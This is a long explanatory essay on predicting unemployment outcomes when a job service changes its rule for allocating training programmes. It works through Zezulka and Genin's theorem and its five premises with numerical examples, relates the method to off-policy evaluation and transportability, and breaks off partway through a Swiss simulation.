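# Predicting outcomes under a new allocation rule from old treatment effects: stable effects, no feedback and no unprecedented decisions

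## Forecasting outcomes when the rule for giving out programmes changes

An allocation rule is the way a public service assigns people to programmes, whether caseworkers decide by judgement, an algorithm decides, or both decide together. Forecasting under a new allocation rule means estimating what outcomes a change of rule will bring before the service makes it. Hospitals face this problem when they revise their admission criteria, and schools face it when they choose which pupils get help to avoid dropping out. Public employment services, which register unemployed people and support their search for a job, face it because many of them now use statistical models to predict who will stay unemployed for long, and some let the prediction influence who gets help.

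A job service might have several years of records showing each person's age, schooling and work history at registration, the programme a caseworker chose, and whether the person was still unemployed twelve months after the programme began. Caseworkers have so far used their own judgement to decide who gets vocational training, but from next year a score will guide them. Before the change, the director wants to predict next year's rate of long-term unemployment, overall and for women and men separately. Zezulka and Genin (2024) similarly argue in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* that anyone who wants to know whether an algorithm will widen an inequality has to compare the situation before its deployment with the situation likely to arise afterwards. This is difficult because the director only has data from before the change.

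### A small job service in numbers

Suppose the service registers 1,000 people a year and has one programme, a vocational course with 200 places. The characteristics it records before assignment are the covariates. For simplicity, assume only one of them matters, a person's work record, which is either steady or patchy. The covariate pool is the distribution of covariates among the people awaiting assignment, here 600 with steady records and 400 with patchy ones.

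Each person has two potential outcomes, one with the course and one without it. Only one occurs, so nobody can observe the difference between them for a single person. Researchers can hope to estimate the average difference among people with the same covariates, called the conditional average treatment effect (CATE). The propensity is the probability that a person with given covariates gets the course under a given rule. The figures below are invented.

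| | Steady record | Patchy record |
|---|---|---|
| People per year | 600 | 400 |
| Long-term unemployed without the course | 30% | 60% |
| Long-term unemployed with the course | 20% | 40% |
| CATE | −10 points | −20 points |
| Propensity, old rule | 25% (150 places) | 12.5% (50 places) |
| Propensity, new rule | 0% | 50% (200 places) |

Under either rule, a group's rate of long-term unemployment is the propensity times its rate with the course, plus one minus the propensity times its rate without it. The old rule yields 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 30 = 27.5% for people with steady records and 0.125 × 40 + 0.875 × 60 = 57.5% for people with patchy ones. Weighting the groups by size gives an overall rate of 39.5%. The new rule reserves all 200 places for people with patchy records and allocates them by lottery. Their rate falls to 50%, the rate for people with steady records rises to 30%, and the overall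 rate falls to 38%. The course and the number of places are unchanged. Fifteen fewer people end up long-term unemployed because 150 places have moved from people whose risk the course lowers by 10 points to people whose risk it lowers by 20.

The director also asked about women and men. Suppose there are 500 of each, half the women and 30% of the men have patchy records, and gender makes no further difference among people with the same work record. Then the rate for women falls from 42.5% to 40%, the rate for men falls from 36.5% to 36%, and the gap shrinks from 6 points to 4. Whether this justifies the loss to people with steady records is a political question, but the service can at least use these figures when debating it.

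### Why a risk score cannot give the answer

A risk score predicts a bad outcome from covariates. Fitted to the old records in the example, it would be 27.5% for people with steady records and 57.5% for people with patchy ones, and both predictions would be correct. Suppose instead that the course did nothing for people with patchy records, so that 57.5% of them became long-term unemployed with or without it. The scores would be the same, but the new rule would give every place to someone the course did not help, and the overall rate would rise to 41% instead of falling to 38%. An analyst could tell these two situations apart by comparing trained with untrained people in the records, but could not tell the director from the score alone whether the rate would go up or down.

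More accurate prediction does not solve this problem. According to the OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers*, 95% of the predictions from OTT, the Estonian employment service's decision-support tool, are correct. But those predictions are about what happens to people given the help they currently get.

In 1997 Gregory Cooper and colleagues published a study from Pittsburgh that compared machine-learning methods for predicting death from pneumonia. The predictions were meant to help physicians decide at intake which patients to admit to hospital and which to treat as outpatients. The models associated a history of asthma with a lower risk of dying, even though asthma is a lung disease. Genin and Zezulka stress in *Prediction, Projection and Performativity* (2025) that this association was real. Physicians had often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care,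 where aggressive treatment brought their mortality below that of pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used the models to admit only high-risk patients would have sent the asthmatics home without the treatment that had made them low-risk.

The physician at intake needs to know how a patient with asthma would fare without being admitted to hospital, but the old records contain almost no such patients who weren't admitted. This problem can arise without anyone making a mistake in the ordinary sense. The care was good, the data were sound, and the predictions would have scored well on a held-out sample of old patients.

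A job service can make the same mistake in the opposite direction. Suppose some workers did badly because they rarely got the effective courses. Their risk scores are therefore high, a caseworker concludes that nothing will help them, and the courses go to others. The workers do badly, as predicted, and the service takes the result as confirmation. The Pittsburgh error would have come to light, because more asthmatics would have died than the model predicted. The job service's error seems to me more worrying for anyone running a public programme, since routine accuracy checks will never catch it.

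### Predicting what would happen under each option

*From fair predictions to just decisions* (2022), a paper in sociological theory, describes the usual two-step procedure. An institution first predicts some criterion for each candidate from past data, then ranks the candidates by it and gives the available units to those at the top. One of the paper's examples of a criterion is whether a job seeker would find work without further support. Past data contain this potential outcome only for people who received no support, so a model trained on everybody's actual outcomes does not predict it.

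Zezulka and Genin build their argument in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (2025) on this mistake. Suppose a physician hears that a patient is high-risk. She may take this to mean that he will do badly whatever she does, which is a reason to give the bed to someone else, or that he will do badly unless she steps in, which is a reason to admit him at once. A standard statistical prediction means only that the patient is high-risk if everyone proceeds as usual, giving him whatever treatment patients like him used to get, so it supports neither reading. A physician who has yet to choose the treatment can't rely on it as gamblers and insurers can.

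In symbols, let D be 1 if a person gets the programme and 0 if not, and let Y¹ and Y⁰ be the two potential outcomes. The actual outcome is then

Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D).

In the terminology that Zezulka and Genin adopt, a forecast estimates Y, which mixes the two potential outcomes in proportions set by the old rule, while a projection estimates Y⁰ and Y¹ separately. For the asthmatics with pneumonia, Y was close to Y¹, and the danger was mistaking it for Y⁰. The reverse is true for workers whom caseworkers seldom sent to good courses, because their Y is close to Y⁰. In the small job service, the forecast for a patchy record is 57.5%, while the projection is the pair 60% and 40%. The director needs both numbers in the pair to work out what a different propensity would do.

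Another way to deal with predictions that alter what they predict is to adjust each prediction until it comes true once people act on it. Zezulka and Genin apply this to the asthmatics. Patients predicted to be at high risk get intensive care and survive, while those predicted to be at low risk are sent home and die, so both predictions turn out wrong. The only accurate prediction is a middling risk that leads to middling care, which serves the patients poorly. A further approach skips the predictions and has the algorithm output the allocation itself, optimised for a goal fixed beforehand. The allocation may be very good by that standard, but a list of the hundred people who would gain most does not show how much the next person would have gained, or what the rate of long-term unemployment will be. Evaluating the allocation afterwards again requires estimates of potential outcomes.

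Thomas Grote and Oliver Buchholz, to whom Zezulka and Genin reply, hold that the difficulties of projection favour ordinary forecasts, at least for decisions that don't affect the predicted event. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, for example, needs only a weather forecast. Zezulka and Genin grant that such cases exist and leave open how common they are, but cite case studies by Sharma and Wilder (2024) in which targeting by estimated effects usually worked better than targeting by predicted risk. The director's question is different from the umbrella case because the course is supposed to change the outcome. Still, the critics have a point about evidence. A service can check a forecast against next year's figures person by person, whereas a projection covers each person's outcome both with and without the course, and only one of these ever happens. Projections also depend on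 past practice, because data about a programme exist only where someone has tried it.

Zezulka and Genin also assume that announcing a projection changes who gets a programme but not how the programme affects them. They consider this usually realistic when the person who decides on the treatment does not also deliver it. That seems fair for a course taught by an outside provider. It is less obvious for counselling, because the caseworker who reads the score may well provide it.

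### The Flemish and the Austrian rule

How a service uses a score is a separate choice from how it computes one, and two European services chose almost opposite policies. In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, the employment service VDAB gives priority to people at the highest risk. Zezulka and Genin note that the scores helped caseworkers and managers decide whom to contact first. A rule that hands out training in the same order goes beyond this documented use.

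The Austrian employment service, the AMS, planned to sort newly unemployed people into three groups: those with good prospects over the next six months, those with bad prospects over the next two years, and everyone in between. Most support would go to the middle group. Advocates of the plan argued that programmes are expensive, that people with good prospects will find work anyway, and that people with very bad prospects will not find it even with help.

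The last step of that argument is a claim about effects, whereas the Austrian scores were predictions of risk. The small job service has no middle group, but it can show why the claim matters. If the service gives no places to people with patchy records and all 200 to the others, long-term unemployment rises to 40%, half a point higher than under the old rule, because the course helps most where the risk is highest. If the course had been useless for people with patchy records, the same decision would have been the efficient one. Zezulka and Genin call supporters of the Austrian approach "hawks" and people who would help the worst-off first "doves". Part of the disagreement between the two camps is clearly factual, and estimates of the CATE could settle that part, as Zezulka and Genin try to do in a simulation with Swiss records.

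The Flemish model is still in use. VDAB's *Werkzoekendenbericht augustus 2026* (2026) describes an AI model that estimates daily each job seeker's chance of working at least 28 days within six months. VDAB combines this estimate with counsellors' assessments. At the end of August 2026 it classed 58% of 219,218 job seekers as far from the labour market, because their estimated chance was below 35%, because health or welfare problems had to be dealt with first, or both. Because this group is so large, giving priority to high-risk job seekers still leaves open much of the choice of whom to help first. Counsellors also decide who enters intensive guidance, according to a VDAB brochure (2026). The Austrian system no longer exists. The data protection authority stopped it in August 2020, before its planned nationwide start, and the AMS had to delete the data. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG)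 rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the Federal Administrative Court found the system lawful on 1 September 2025. It also refers to the system's "continued use", but according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the head of the AMS rules out reviving it.

Profiling is common elsewhere. In the OECD's 2023 survey, 78% of employment services used profiling tools and about one in six used AI for profiling. Only 34% had tools for targeting programmes, and these were often a by-product of sorting people by risk. The OECD's *Harnessing the potential of digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Dutch service offers an early face-to-face interview only to people at high risk and serves the rest online for the first six months. In Germany, *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) tests allocation by predicted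 risk on linked administrative data that the agencies have not yet built into their daily work.

Zezulka and Genin's argument relies on five premises to predict next year's rate under any such rule from old records. Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome of the programme the person received. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same covariates, the programme each person received was unrelated to their potential outcomes. No Unprecedented Decisions means that the new rule gives no one a programme that people with the same covariates never received before. Stable CATE means that each potential outcome keeps its distribution among people with given covariates. No Feedback means that the distribution of covariates stays the same.

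## The argument from old data to outcomes under a new rule

Researchers often warn that results from one setting may not hold in another, but they less often state precisely when the results do hold. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, suggest that this is because a stated assumption invites objections, so researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". The five premises at the end of the previous section state their assumptions openly. Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, proved that together these premises are enough to calculate the outcome rate under a new allocation rule from old records and a description of the rule. They tried the result on an invented employment service a year before they applied it to Swiss records.

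### The premises in symbols

Let A be the characteristic whose groups the director wants to compare, such as gender, and let X be the other covariates, such as work record. D is the programme a person gets, with "no programme" as one possible value. Y is 1 if the person becomes long-term unemployed and 0 if not, and Yᵈ is the potential outcome under programme d. P_pre and P_post are probabilities under the old and the new rule. Lower-case letters stand for particular values, so P_post(d | a, x) is the new rule's propensity for programme d among people in group a with covariates x. A risk score computed from A and X needs no separate symbol, because A and X determine it.

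- Consistency: Y = Σ_d Yᵈ · 1[D = d], where 1[D = d] equals 1 for people who received programme d and 0 for everyone else.
- Unconfoundedness: for every d, Yᵈ is independent of D given A and X, under the old rule and under the new one.
- No Unprecedented Decisions: if P_post(d | a, x) > 0, then P_pre(d | a, x) > 0.
- Stable CATE: P_pre(Yᵈ = y | a, x) = P_post(Yᵈ = y | a, x) for every d.
- No Feedback: P_pre(a, x) = P_post(a, x).

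Consistency extends the earlier equation for Y from two options to any number. No Unprecedented Decisions limits only what a new rule can start doing. The new rule in the small job service may stop giving the course to people with steady records, but it could not have started giving it to people with patchy records if none of them had ever taken it. Stable CATE requires that people with patchy records still have a 60% risk without the course and a 40% risk with it. The same 20-point fall from a different starting level would not satisfy it.

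The premises leave one thing free to change, which is who gets what. Zezulka and Genin call this the algorithmic effect, the intended change in propensities that comes from using the algorithm:

P_pre(d | a, x) ≠ P_post(d | a, x).

Computer scientists use "performativity" for any way that acting on a prediction shifts the outcomes it was trained on. The argument allows only one kind, the algorithmic effect, which is also the reason for adopting the algorithm.

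### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of Zezulka and Genin covers any group a that has members under the new rule. If the five premises hold, then

P_post(Y = y | a) = Σ P_pre(Y = y | a, x, d) · P_pre(x | a) · P_post(d | a, x),

where the sum runs over every combination of covariates x and programme d that occurs in group a under the new rule. The first factor is the outcome rate among past recipients of programme d with those covariates. The second is the share of the group that has those covariates, and the third is how often the new rule will give them that programme.

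For women in the small job service, half of whom have patchy records, the sum has three terms. Women with steady records, none of whom take the course, contribute 0.5 × 1 × 30 = 15 points. Women with patchy records contribute 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 10 points with the course and 0.5 × 0.5 × 60 = 15 points without it. The total is the 40% given earlier.

The proof starts from the unknown rate under the new rule and replaces one piece of it at a time.

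1. P_post(Y = y | a) = Σ P_post(Y = y | a, x, d) · P_post(x, d | a). This is the law of total probability, which splits the group into cells and adds them up again. It needs no premise.
2. P_post(x, d | a) = P_post(x | a) · P_post(d | a, x). This follows from the definition of conditional probability and also needs no premise.
3. P_post(x | a) = P_pre(x | a), by No Feedback. The second factor of the theorem is now in place, and so is the third. What remains is the outcome rate within each cell.
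4. P_post(Y = y | a, x, d) = P_post(Yᵈ = y | a, x, d), by Consistency under the new rule. Among people who got programme d, the actual outcome is the potential outcome under d.
5. P_post(Yᵈ = y | a, x, d) = P_post(Yᵈ = y | a, x), by Unconfoundedness under the new rule. Those who got the programme are typical of everyone with the same covariates.
6. P_post(Yᵈ = y | a, x) = P_pre(Yᵈ = y | a, x), by Stable CATE. Only this step carries an outcome rate from one rule to the other.
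7. P_pre(Yᵈ = y | a, x) = P_pre(Yᵈ = y | a, x, d), by Unconfoundedness under the old rule.
8. P_pre(Yᵈ = y | a, x, d) = P_pre(Y = y | a, x, d), by Consistency under the old rule. The right-hand side is a rate that an analyst can read off the records.

Steps 7 and 8 depend on No Unprecedented Decisions, although it does not appear as an equation in this chain. Without it, the rates in those steps may be undefined, because a rate among past recipients exists only if there were past recipients. Zezulka and Genin therefore begin their proof by checking that every cell with people in it under the new rule also had people in it under the old one. No Feedback guarantees that people with those covariates were considered for assignment before, and No Unprecedented Decisions guarantees that some of them got the programme.

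The argument assumes unconfoundedness twice, in step 7 for the past and in step 5 for the future. Any evaluation of a programme from administrative records needs the assumption in step 7. Step 5 holds by design if software or a lottery makes the assignment from A and X alone. If caseworkers can still choose among people with patchy records, they may pick those who would do unusually well on the course, and the rate among the trained would then fall below 40%.

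Unlike the other two factors, the last one, P_post(d | a, x), is not in any record, because the new rule has not yet operated. Zezulka and Genin describe it as a supposition, and an analyst has to build it from the proposal. For the Austrian plan, the simplest model gives a programme to everyone whose risk score lies between a lower and an upper limit and to nobody else. A forecast can therefore fail even when all five premises hold, because the service may not carry out the rule as described. Suppose caseworkers in the small job service allocate half the places by the new rule and half as they always did. The propensities are then halfway between old and new, so long-term unemployment is 38.75% and the improvement is half of what was promised.

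The formula is older than its use for job services. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013), a reprint of a 1994 conference paper, derived the effect of a policy that assigns treatment with a chosen probability for each value of the covariates. Pearl noted that the new probabilities are "specified externally", so only the effect of each treatment given the covariates has to be established. His derivation holds the distribution of covariates fixed because a treatment cannot change characteristics that a person had beforehand. For a public service, No Feedback is a stronger assumption, because treatment can change the characteristics people have when they next register. People who found a job through last year's course, for example, may register again with a different work record, which would change next year's pool.

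### The 2023 toy model

Zezulka and Genin's invented employment service satisfies all five premises by construction. Half the registered unemployed are women. Of the women, 60% have care duties, compared with 20% of the others. In each group, 20% have high schooling. The baseline risk of long-term unemployment is 50%. Care duties add 30 percentage points, high schooling subtracts 20, and the service's programme subtracts another 20 for everyone who gets it. Gender affects the risk only through care duties.

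Under the old rule, the service gives the programme to a random 40% of people. Zezulka and Genin chose a random rule because studies of several countries had found that caseworkers' assignments were close to random. The service then trains a risk score on gender, care duties and schooling, and considers two automatic rules. The Flemish-style rule gives the programme to everyone above the 60th percentile of risk, which in this model means everyone with care duties. The Austrian-style rule gives it to a random two-thirds of people between the 30th and the 70th percentile.

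| | No care duties, low schooling | No care duties, high schooling | Care duties, low schooling | Care duties, high schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of women | 32% | 8% | 48% | 12% |
| Share of others | 64% | 16% | 16% | 4% |
| Long-term unemployed without the programme | 50% | 30% | 80% | 60% |
| Long-term unemployed with the programme | 30% | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| Propensity, old rule | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
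| Propensity, Flemish-style | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Propensity, Austrian-style, women | 66.7% | 0% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Propensity, Austrian-style, others | 66.7% | 0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Theorem 1 turns these columns into forecasts. For women under the Flemish-style rule, the sum is 0.32 × 50 + 0.08 × 30 + 0.48 × 60 + 0.12 × 40 = 52%. The same calculation gives the other entries below. (Anyone checking them against the paper's appendix should know that the captions of its two tables appear to be swapped.)

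| | Women | Others | Gap in points | Overall | Share treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 56% | 44% | 12 | 50% | 40% |
| Flemish-style | 52% | 48% | 4 | 50% | 40% |
| Austrian-style | 58% | 41% | 17 | 49.5% | 42.7% |

The Austrian-style rule produces a wider gap and a slightly lower overall rate, but the rate is lower only because the rule treats more people. Because the programme helps everyone equally, the overall rate is 58% minus 20 points times the share treated, whoever is treated. Zezulka and Genin meant to treat 40% of the population. They put the eligible at about 60%, so they gave each eligible person a two-in-three chance of treatment. But the groups they list as eligible make up 44% of women and 84% of the others, or 64% of everyone, so the lottery treats 42.7% of the population. With a five-in-eight chance, the rule would treat exactly 40%, the overall rate would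 be 50% as under the other two rules, and the gap would still be 17 points.

Every place does the same good in the toy model, so all ways of distributing a fixed number of places are equally efficient. The model therefore can't be used to settle the dispute between hawks and doves over efficiency. A rule can still change the gap, which is 12 points minus 20 times the difference between the treated share of women and the treated share of the others. Unlike the small job service, the toy model has no unequal effects, and Zezulka and Genin list them among the extensions it still needs.

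The widening of the gap depends on one cell. Under the Austrian-style rule as described, women with care duties and low schooling are ineligible, while others with the same care duties and schooling enter the lottery, although their true risks are identical. A score fitted to unlimited data from this model would give both groups the same value. Because together they make up the top 32% of the population, the 70th percentile would fall on that value and they would all be eligible. With 40% of the population treated, the gap would then be 11.3 points, slightly narrower than before the reform. If the service instead excluded everyone in that cell, the gap would be 15.4 points. The split in the paper presumably reflects a small chance difference between the fitted scores. This doesn't affect the theorem, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on exactly where a cut-off falls when many people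 have nearly the same score.

Both rules use the same risk score, so a fairness test applied to the score alone would give the same result for both. But one rule cuts the gap to a third of its size, and the other, as described, widens it by five points. This is Zezulka and Genin's main reason for evaluating rules by their outcomes.

### When only the differences between programmes are stable

The argument uses stable CATE to carry outcome rates over from the old rule to the new one. In its full form, this premise holds both potential outcomes fixed. A director might find it easier to believe a weaker premise that fixes only the treatment effects. For example, next year's labour market might be worse for everybody, while the course still lowers the risk by 10 points for people with steady records and by 20 for people with patchy ones. We can't predict next year's rate from the weaker premise,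 but we can predict how much that rate would differ between the new rule and the old one.

To see why, let r(x) be next year's unknown rate without the course among people with covariates x, and let e_old(x) and e_new(x) be the propensities for the course. Under either rule, people with covariates x have a rate of r(x) plus the propensity times the CATE. Averaging over the covariate pool gives

rate under the old rule = Σ P(x) · [r(x) + e_old(x) · CATE(x)],

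rate under the new rule = Σ P(x) · [r(x) + e_new(x) · CATE(x)].

The unknown r(x) is in both lines with the same weight, so it disappears on subtraction:

new rate − old rate = Σ P(x) · [e_new(x) − e_old(x)] · CATE(x).

For the small job service, the two terms are 0.6 × (0 − 0.25) × (−10) = +1.5 points and 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.125) × (−20) = −3 points. Their sum is −1.5 points, so the new rule lowers long-term unemployment by 1.5 points, which matches the drop from 39.5% to 38% found earlier. The calculation uses neither the 30% nor the 60%.

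Suppose a recession adds five points to every risk in the original table. The rate under the new rule is then 43%, five points above the forecast of 38%. Under the old rule it would have been 44.5%, so the forecast improvement of 1.5 points is exactly right. Someone who compared this year's 39.5% with next year's 43% would wrongly conclude that the reform had failed. The same formula works within each group, with the group's own covariate shares as weights. It gives rates 2.5 points lower for women and 0.5 points lower for men than they would have been under the old rule, so the gap is two points narrower, whatever the recession does to r(x).

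This distinction helps with a difficulty in Zezulka and Genin's account. They concede that a serious downturn could violate No Unprecedented Decisions, Stable CATE and No Feedback together, but hold that this does not undermine their method, because they want to estimate the effect of the rule with everything else equal, not predict the economy. That reply is sound for comparing two rules in the same period, but not for forecasting the level of next year's outcomes, which requires potential outcomes to stay the same over time as well as across rules. A service that has to budget for next year's unemployed needs that forecast, while one that only has to choose between two rules can use the comparison, provided the downturn has not also changed the effect of the course.

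The other premises still apply. The covariate pool must be the same whichever rule the service adopts, and the CATE estimates must be unconfounded. No Unprecedented Decisions is still enough to make every needed estimate possible. If the propensities differ for some kind of person, one option becomes rarer under the new rule, so it must have occurred before. The other becomes more common, so by that premise it must have occurred before too. The old records therefore contain people of that kind both with and without the course.

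*Longitudinal weighted and trimmed treatment effects with flip interventions* (2025) covers the general case, for single treatments and sequences of treatments. It expresses the difference in outcomes between two rules as averages of potential outcomes, weighted by the differences in assignment probability. A much simpler case appears in *Unbiased Estimation of the Value of an Optimized Policy* (2018), where the old rule treats nobody and the new one treats a fixed set of people. The difference is then the sum of the treatment effects in that set.

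Medical statisticians made the same distinction between levels and differences when applying trial results to patients outside the trial. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and robust methods for causally interpretable meta-analysis*, showed that if only conditional treatment effects carry over, analysts can recover the average effect among the new patients but not their average outcome under each treatment. Boughdiri, Berenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures*, add that outcomes of untreated people in the new population can supply the missing information. In such a case, *Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure* (2026) adds the effect estimated in the old setting to the untreated average from the new one. If people with patchy records have a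 65% risk without the course next year, their risk with it is 65 − 20 = 45%. A job service can do this calculation only after the event, because it takes twelve months to establish that somebody is long-term unemployed.

Whether an effect stays the same also depends on the scale used to measure it. Boughdiri and colleagues point out that an effect can be uniform when measured as a difference and vary when measured as a ratio, or the reverse. In the small job service, the course removes a third of the risk in both groups. Suppose a recession raises the risk without the course by a fifth, to 36% and 72%. If the differences stay at 10 and 20 points, the new rule still lowers the rate by 1.5 points. If the course still removes a third of the risk, the differences grow to 12 and 24 points and the new rule lowers the rate by 1.8 points. Which assumption is right depends on how the course works,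 and we can't tell from old records of a single labour market.

### Off-policy evaluation

Machine-learning researchers use the same formula for what they call off-policy evaluation. For example, a website can use its logs of which advertisement it showed to whom, and who clicked, to estimate how many clicks a different way of choosing advertisements would have brought, without trying it on real visitors. In Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, covariates are "contexts", programmes are "actions", outcomes are "rewards" and allocation rules are "policies". The value of a new policy is its expected reward, averaged over contexts, the actions the policy would choose and the rewards of those actions.

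The "direct method" estimates the average reward for each context and action, then weights these estimates by the new rule's probability of choosing each action. This is Theorem 1 with estimates in place of the true rates. The method averages over the people in the records, so the analyst does not have to model the distribution of covariates. A second method, inverse propensity scoring, reweights the records instead of modelling outcomes. Each person's weight is the probability that the new rule would make the recorded choice for them, divided by the probability that the old rule would.

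In the small job service, 20 of the 50 people with patchy records who took the course became long-term unemployed. The new rule gives such people the course four times as often as the old one, so the 20 count as 80. Of the 350 people with patchy records who didn't take the course, 210 became long-term unemployed, and at a weight of 0.5/0.875 they count as 120. The 135 long-term unemployed among the 450 untrained people with steady records have a weight of 1/0.75 and count as 180. Trained people with steady records have a weight of zero, because the new rule trains nobody like them. The total is 380 in 1,000, again 38%.

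The weight of four makes the forecast sensitive to chance. If 25 of those 50 trainees had happened to become long-term unemployed instead of 20, the rates under the old and new rules would both be 40%, and there would be no predicted gain. With a single covariate, the direct method gives the same figures and has the same weakness. With many covariates, the two methods differ. Dudík and colleagues find that modelling outcomes tends to introduce bias, while reweighting tends to produce large variance, especially when the new policy is very different from the old. Their doubly robust method starts from the outcome model and corrects it with the reweighted errors. It is unbiased if either the outcome model or the propensities are accurate.

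Off-policy evaluation also has counterparts to the five premises, but several are part of the set-up and easy to overlook. No Unprecedented Decisions is an explicit condition, which *Clustering Context in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2025) calls common support. Stable CATE and No Feedback follow from the definition of the problem, in which contexts come from one fixed distribution and the rewards of an action in a given context never change. These assumptions are often reasonable for successive visitors to a website. Dudík and colleagues contrast this case with medical treatment, where what a doctor does today affects the state in which the patient returns.

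The settings differ most in what the analyst knows about the choices. Website software picks an advertisement from recorded information and can log the exact probability of that choice, and the new policy is also software. A job service has to estimate its old propensities from the decisions of caseworkers who may have known more than they recorded, and has to guess how caseworkers will use the new score. The same formula applies in both settings, but the job service has much weaker evidence about the old propensities and the new policy.

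### Transportability

A second, similar argument concerns a new population instead of a new rule. Pearl and Bareinboim define transportability as a licence to transfer causal effects found in experiments to a population where researchers can only conduct observational studies. In their main example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles has measured a treatment's effect at each age, and researchers want to estimate its overall effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can average the Los Angeles effects, weighting each age by its share of New York's population.

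Suppose a neighbouring town has the same two kinds of job seeker as the small job service, but in reversed proportions, with 40% having steady records and 60% patchy ones. If everyone in the home town took the course, 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 40 = 28% would become long-term unemployed. In the neighbouring town, the figure would be 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 40 = 32%. This calculation changes the distribution of covariates but not the treatment, while Theorem 1 changes the propensities but not the distribution of covariates. Both assume that outcomes stay the same among people with the same covariates.

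Pearl and Bareinboim's second example shows how that reliance can fail even when the treatment works in exactly the same way. The trial records language skills instead of age, and skills affect neither the treatment nor the outcome but indicate how old someone is. If New Yorkers acquire the same skills at a younger age, two people with equal scores in the two cities will typically differ in age and so respond differently. An analyst who carried over the effect at each skill level would be wrong. The right procedure depends on why the skill distributions differ, which the analyst cannot learn from data on skills and outcomes alone. Similarly, a patchy work record could indicate poor health in one town and seasonal work in another.

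The two problems can also occur together. *General Transportability of Soft Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) extends the theory to rules that respond to a person's characteristics or involve chance. According to the paper, earlier theory dealt only with interventions that set a treatment to one fixed value for everybody. In one example, a hospital designs a new treatment protocol from its own records and from studies at two other hospitals, each with different patients and a different protocol. The resulting formula takes one factor from each of the two studies, and the new protocol defines the remaining factors, as in Theorem 1.

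The neighbouring town could use the home town's results in this way. If it gave the course by lottery to half of its people with patchy records and to nobody else, its rate would be 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 50 = 42%. A service whose own covariate pool is changing for reasons it understands can make the same substitution, replacing the old pool with the expected new one in the theorem's second factor, as long as people with given covariates still respond to each programme as before.

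## A worked case: reallocating Swiss job seekers on paper

Zezulka and Genin applied Theorem 1 to the records of people who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. Caseworkers there chose programmes at their own discretion, as they still do. The simulation replaces their choices with a risk score and a rule for filling places, then estimates how this would have changed long-term unemployment and the gap between women and men. The records were two decades old when the study appeared in 2024, so the results are more useful for testing the method than for advising Swiss employment offices.

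### The people and the programmes

The dataset covers 100,120 people aged 24 to 55. Zezulka and Genin kept only the German-speaking cantons, because assignment practices differ between the language regions. They also had to deal with an ambiguity in the coding. "No programme" includes people whom a caseworker left without one, but also people who found a job before the caseworker had decided anything. Counting these quick job finders would make doing nothing look effective. Zezulka and Genin therefore estimated when each untreated person would have started a programme, and dropped the 5,076 who had found work by then. This left 64,296 people, whom they divided into two equal halves. They ran the simulation on one half, which looks like this:

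| Option | People | Became long-term unemployed | Estimated average effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 23,785 | 41% | – |
| Job search | 5,868 | 43% | +3.4 |
| Language course | 723 | 48% | −5.3 |
| Personality training | 582 | 37% | −1.8 |
| Computer course | 446 | 24% | −11.4 |
| Vocational training | 423 | 28% | −11.1 |
| Employment programme | 321 | 46% | +1.8 |

The last column compares each programme with no programme, so a minus sign means less long-term unemployment. Job-search programmes had 70% of all programme places, but by these estimates they increased long-term unemployment on average. The two programmes with the largest estimated reductions had 869 places between them.

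The language courses show why the raw rates are a poor guide to a programme's effect. Participants had a higher rate of long-term unemployment than people with no programme, yet the estimated effect of the courses is to reduce that rate by about 5 percentage points. Foreign nationals made up 68% of participants, compared with 37% of people without a programme, and 51.5% of foreign nationals became long-term unemployed, compared with 35.7% of Swiss citizens.

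### Estimating a risk for each person under each option

Theorem 1 uses the outcome rate among past participants with the same covariates. The small job service has only one covariate, so its director can read this rate off a table. The Swiss records contain so many details of each person's work history, background, local labour market and caseworker that hardly any two people match exactly. Zezulka and Genin therefore estimate the rates in four steps.

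1. For each person and each of the seven options, they predict the risk of long-term unemployment from the outcomes of similar people who took that option. Call this prediction μ.
2. They estimate each person's propensity for each option under the old rule. Call it e.
3. They combine the two into a doubly robust score, which for person i and option d is Γ(i, d) = μ(d, Xᵢ) + 1[Dᵢ = d] · (Yᵢ − μ(d, Xᵢ)) / e(d, Xᵢ). For people who did not take the option, the second term is zero and the score is simply the prediction. For people who did, the score adds the error of the prediction, divided by the propensity.
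4. They fit a regression forest, which averages many decision trees, to the scores in one half of the data. The forest then estimates seven risks for each person in the other half. The effect of a programme on a person is the difference between the risk with that programme and the risk with none.

The small job service shows what the third step achieves. Suppose an analyst's model predicts a 35% risk of long-term unemployment for people with patchy records who take the course, but the true figure is 40%. Of the 400 people with patchy records, the 350 who did not take the course each get a score of 35. Among the 50 who did, the 20 who became long-term unemployed each get 35 + (100 − 35)/0.125 = 555, and the other 30 each get 35 + (0 − 35)/0.125 = −245. The trainees' scores make no sense as individual risks, but the average over all 400 people is exactly 40.

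This protection against a wrong model makes the estimates noisier. Only 1.3% of the people in the simulation took vocational training. For a trainee with that propensity, the prediction error is multiplied by 76, so a few lucky or unlucky trainees can move the estimates for everyone who resembles them.

### Risk scores, priority lists and places

For the risk score, Zezulka and Genin fitted a logistic regression to information that an office has at registration. They left out the caseworkers' assessments but kept gender and citizenship. With a cut-off at 50%, the score classifies 64% of people correctly, which is not much better than the 59% from predicting that nobody becomes long-term unemployed. It identifies only 38% of the people who do become long-term unemployed.

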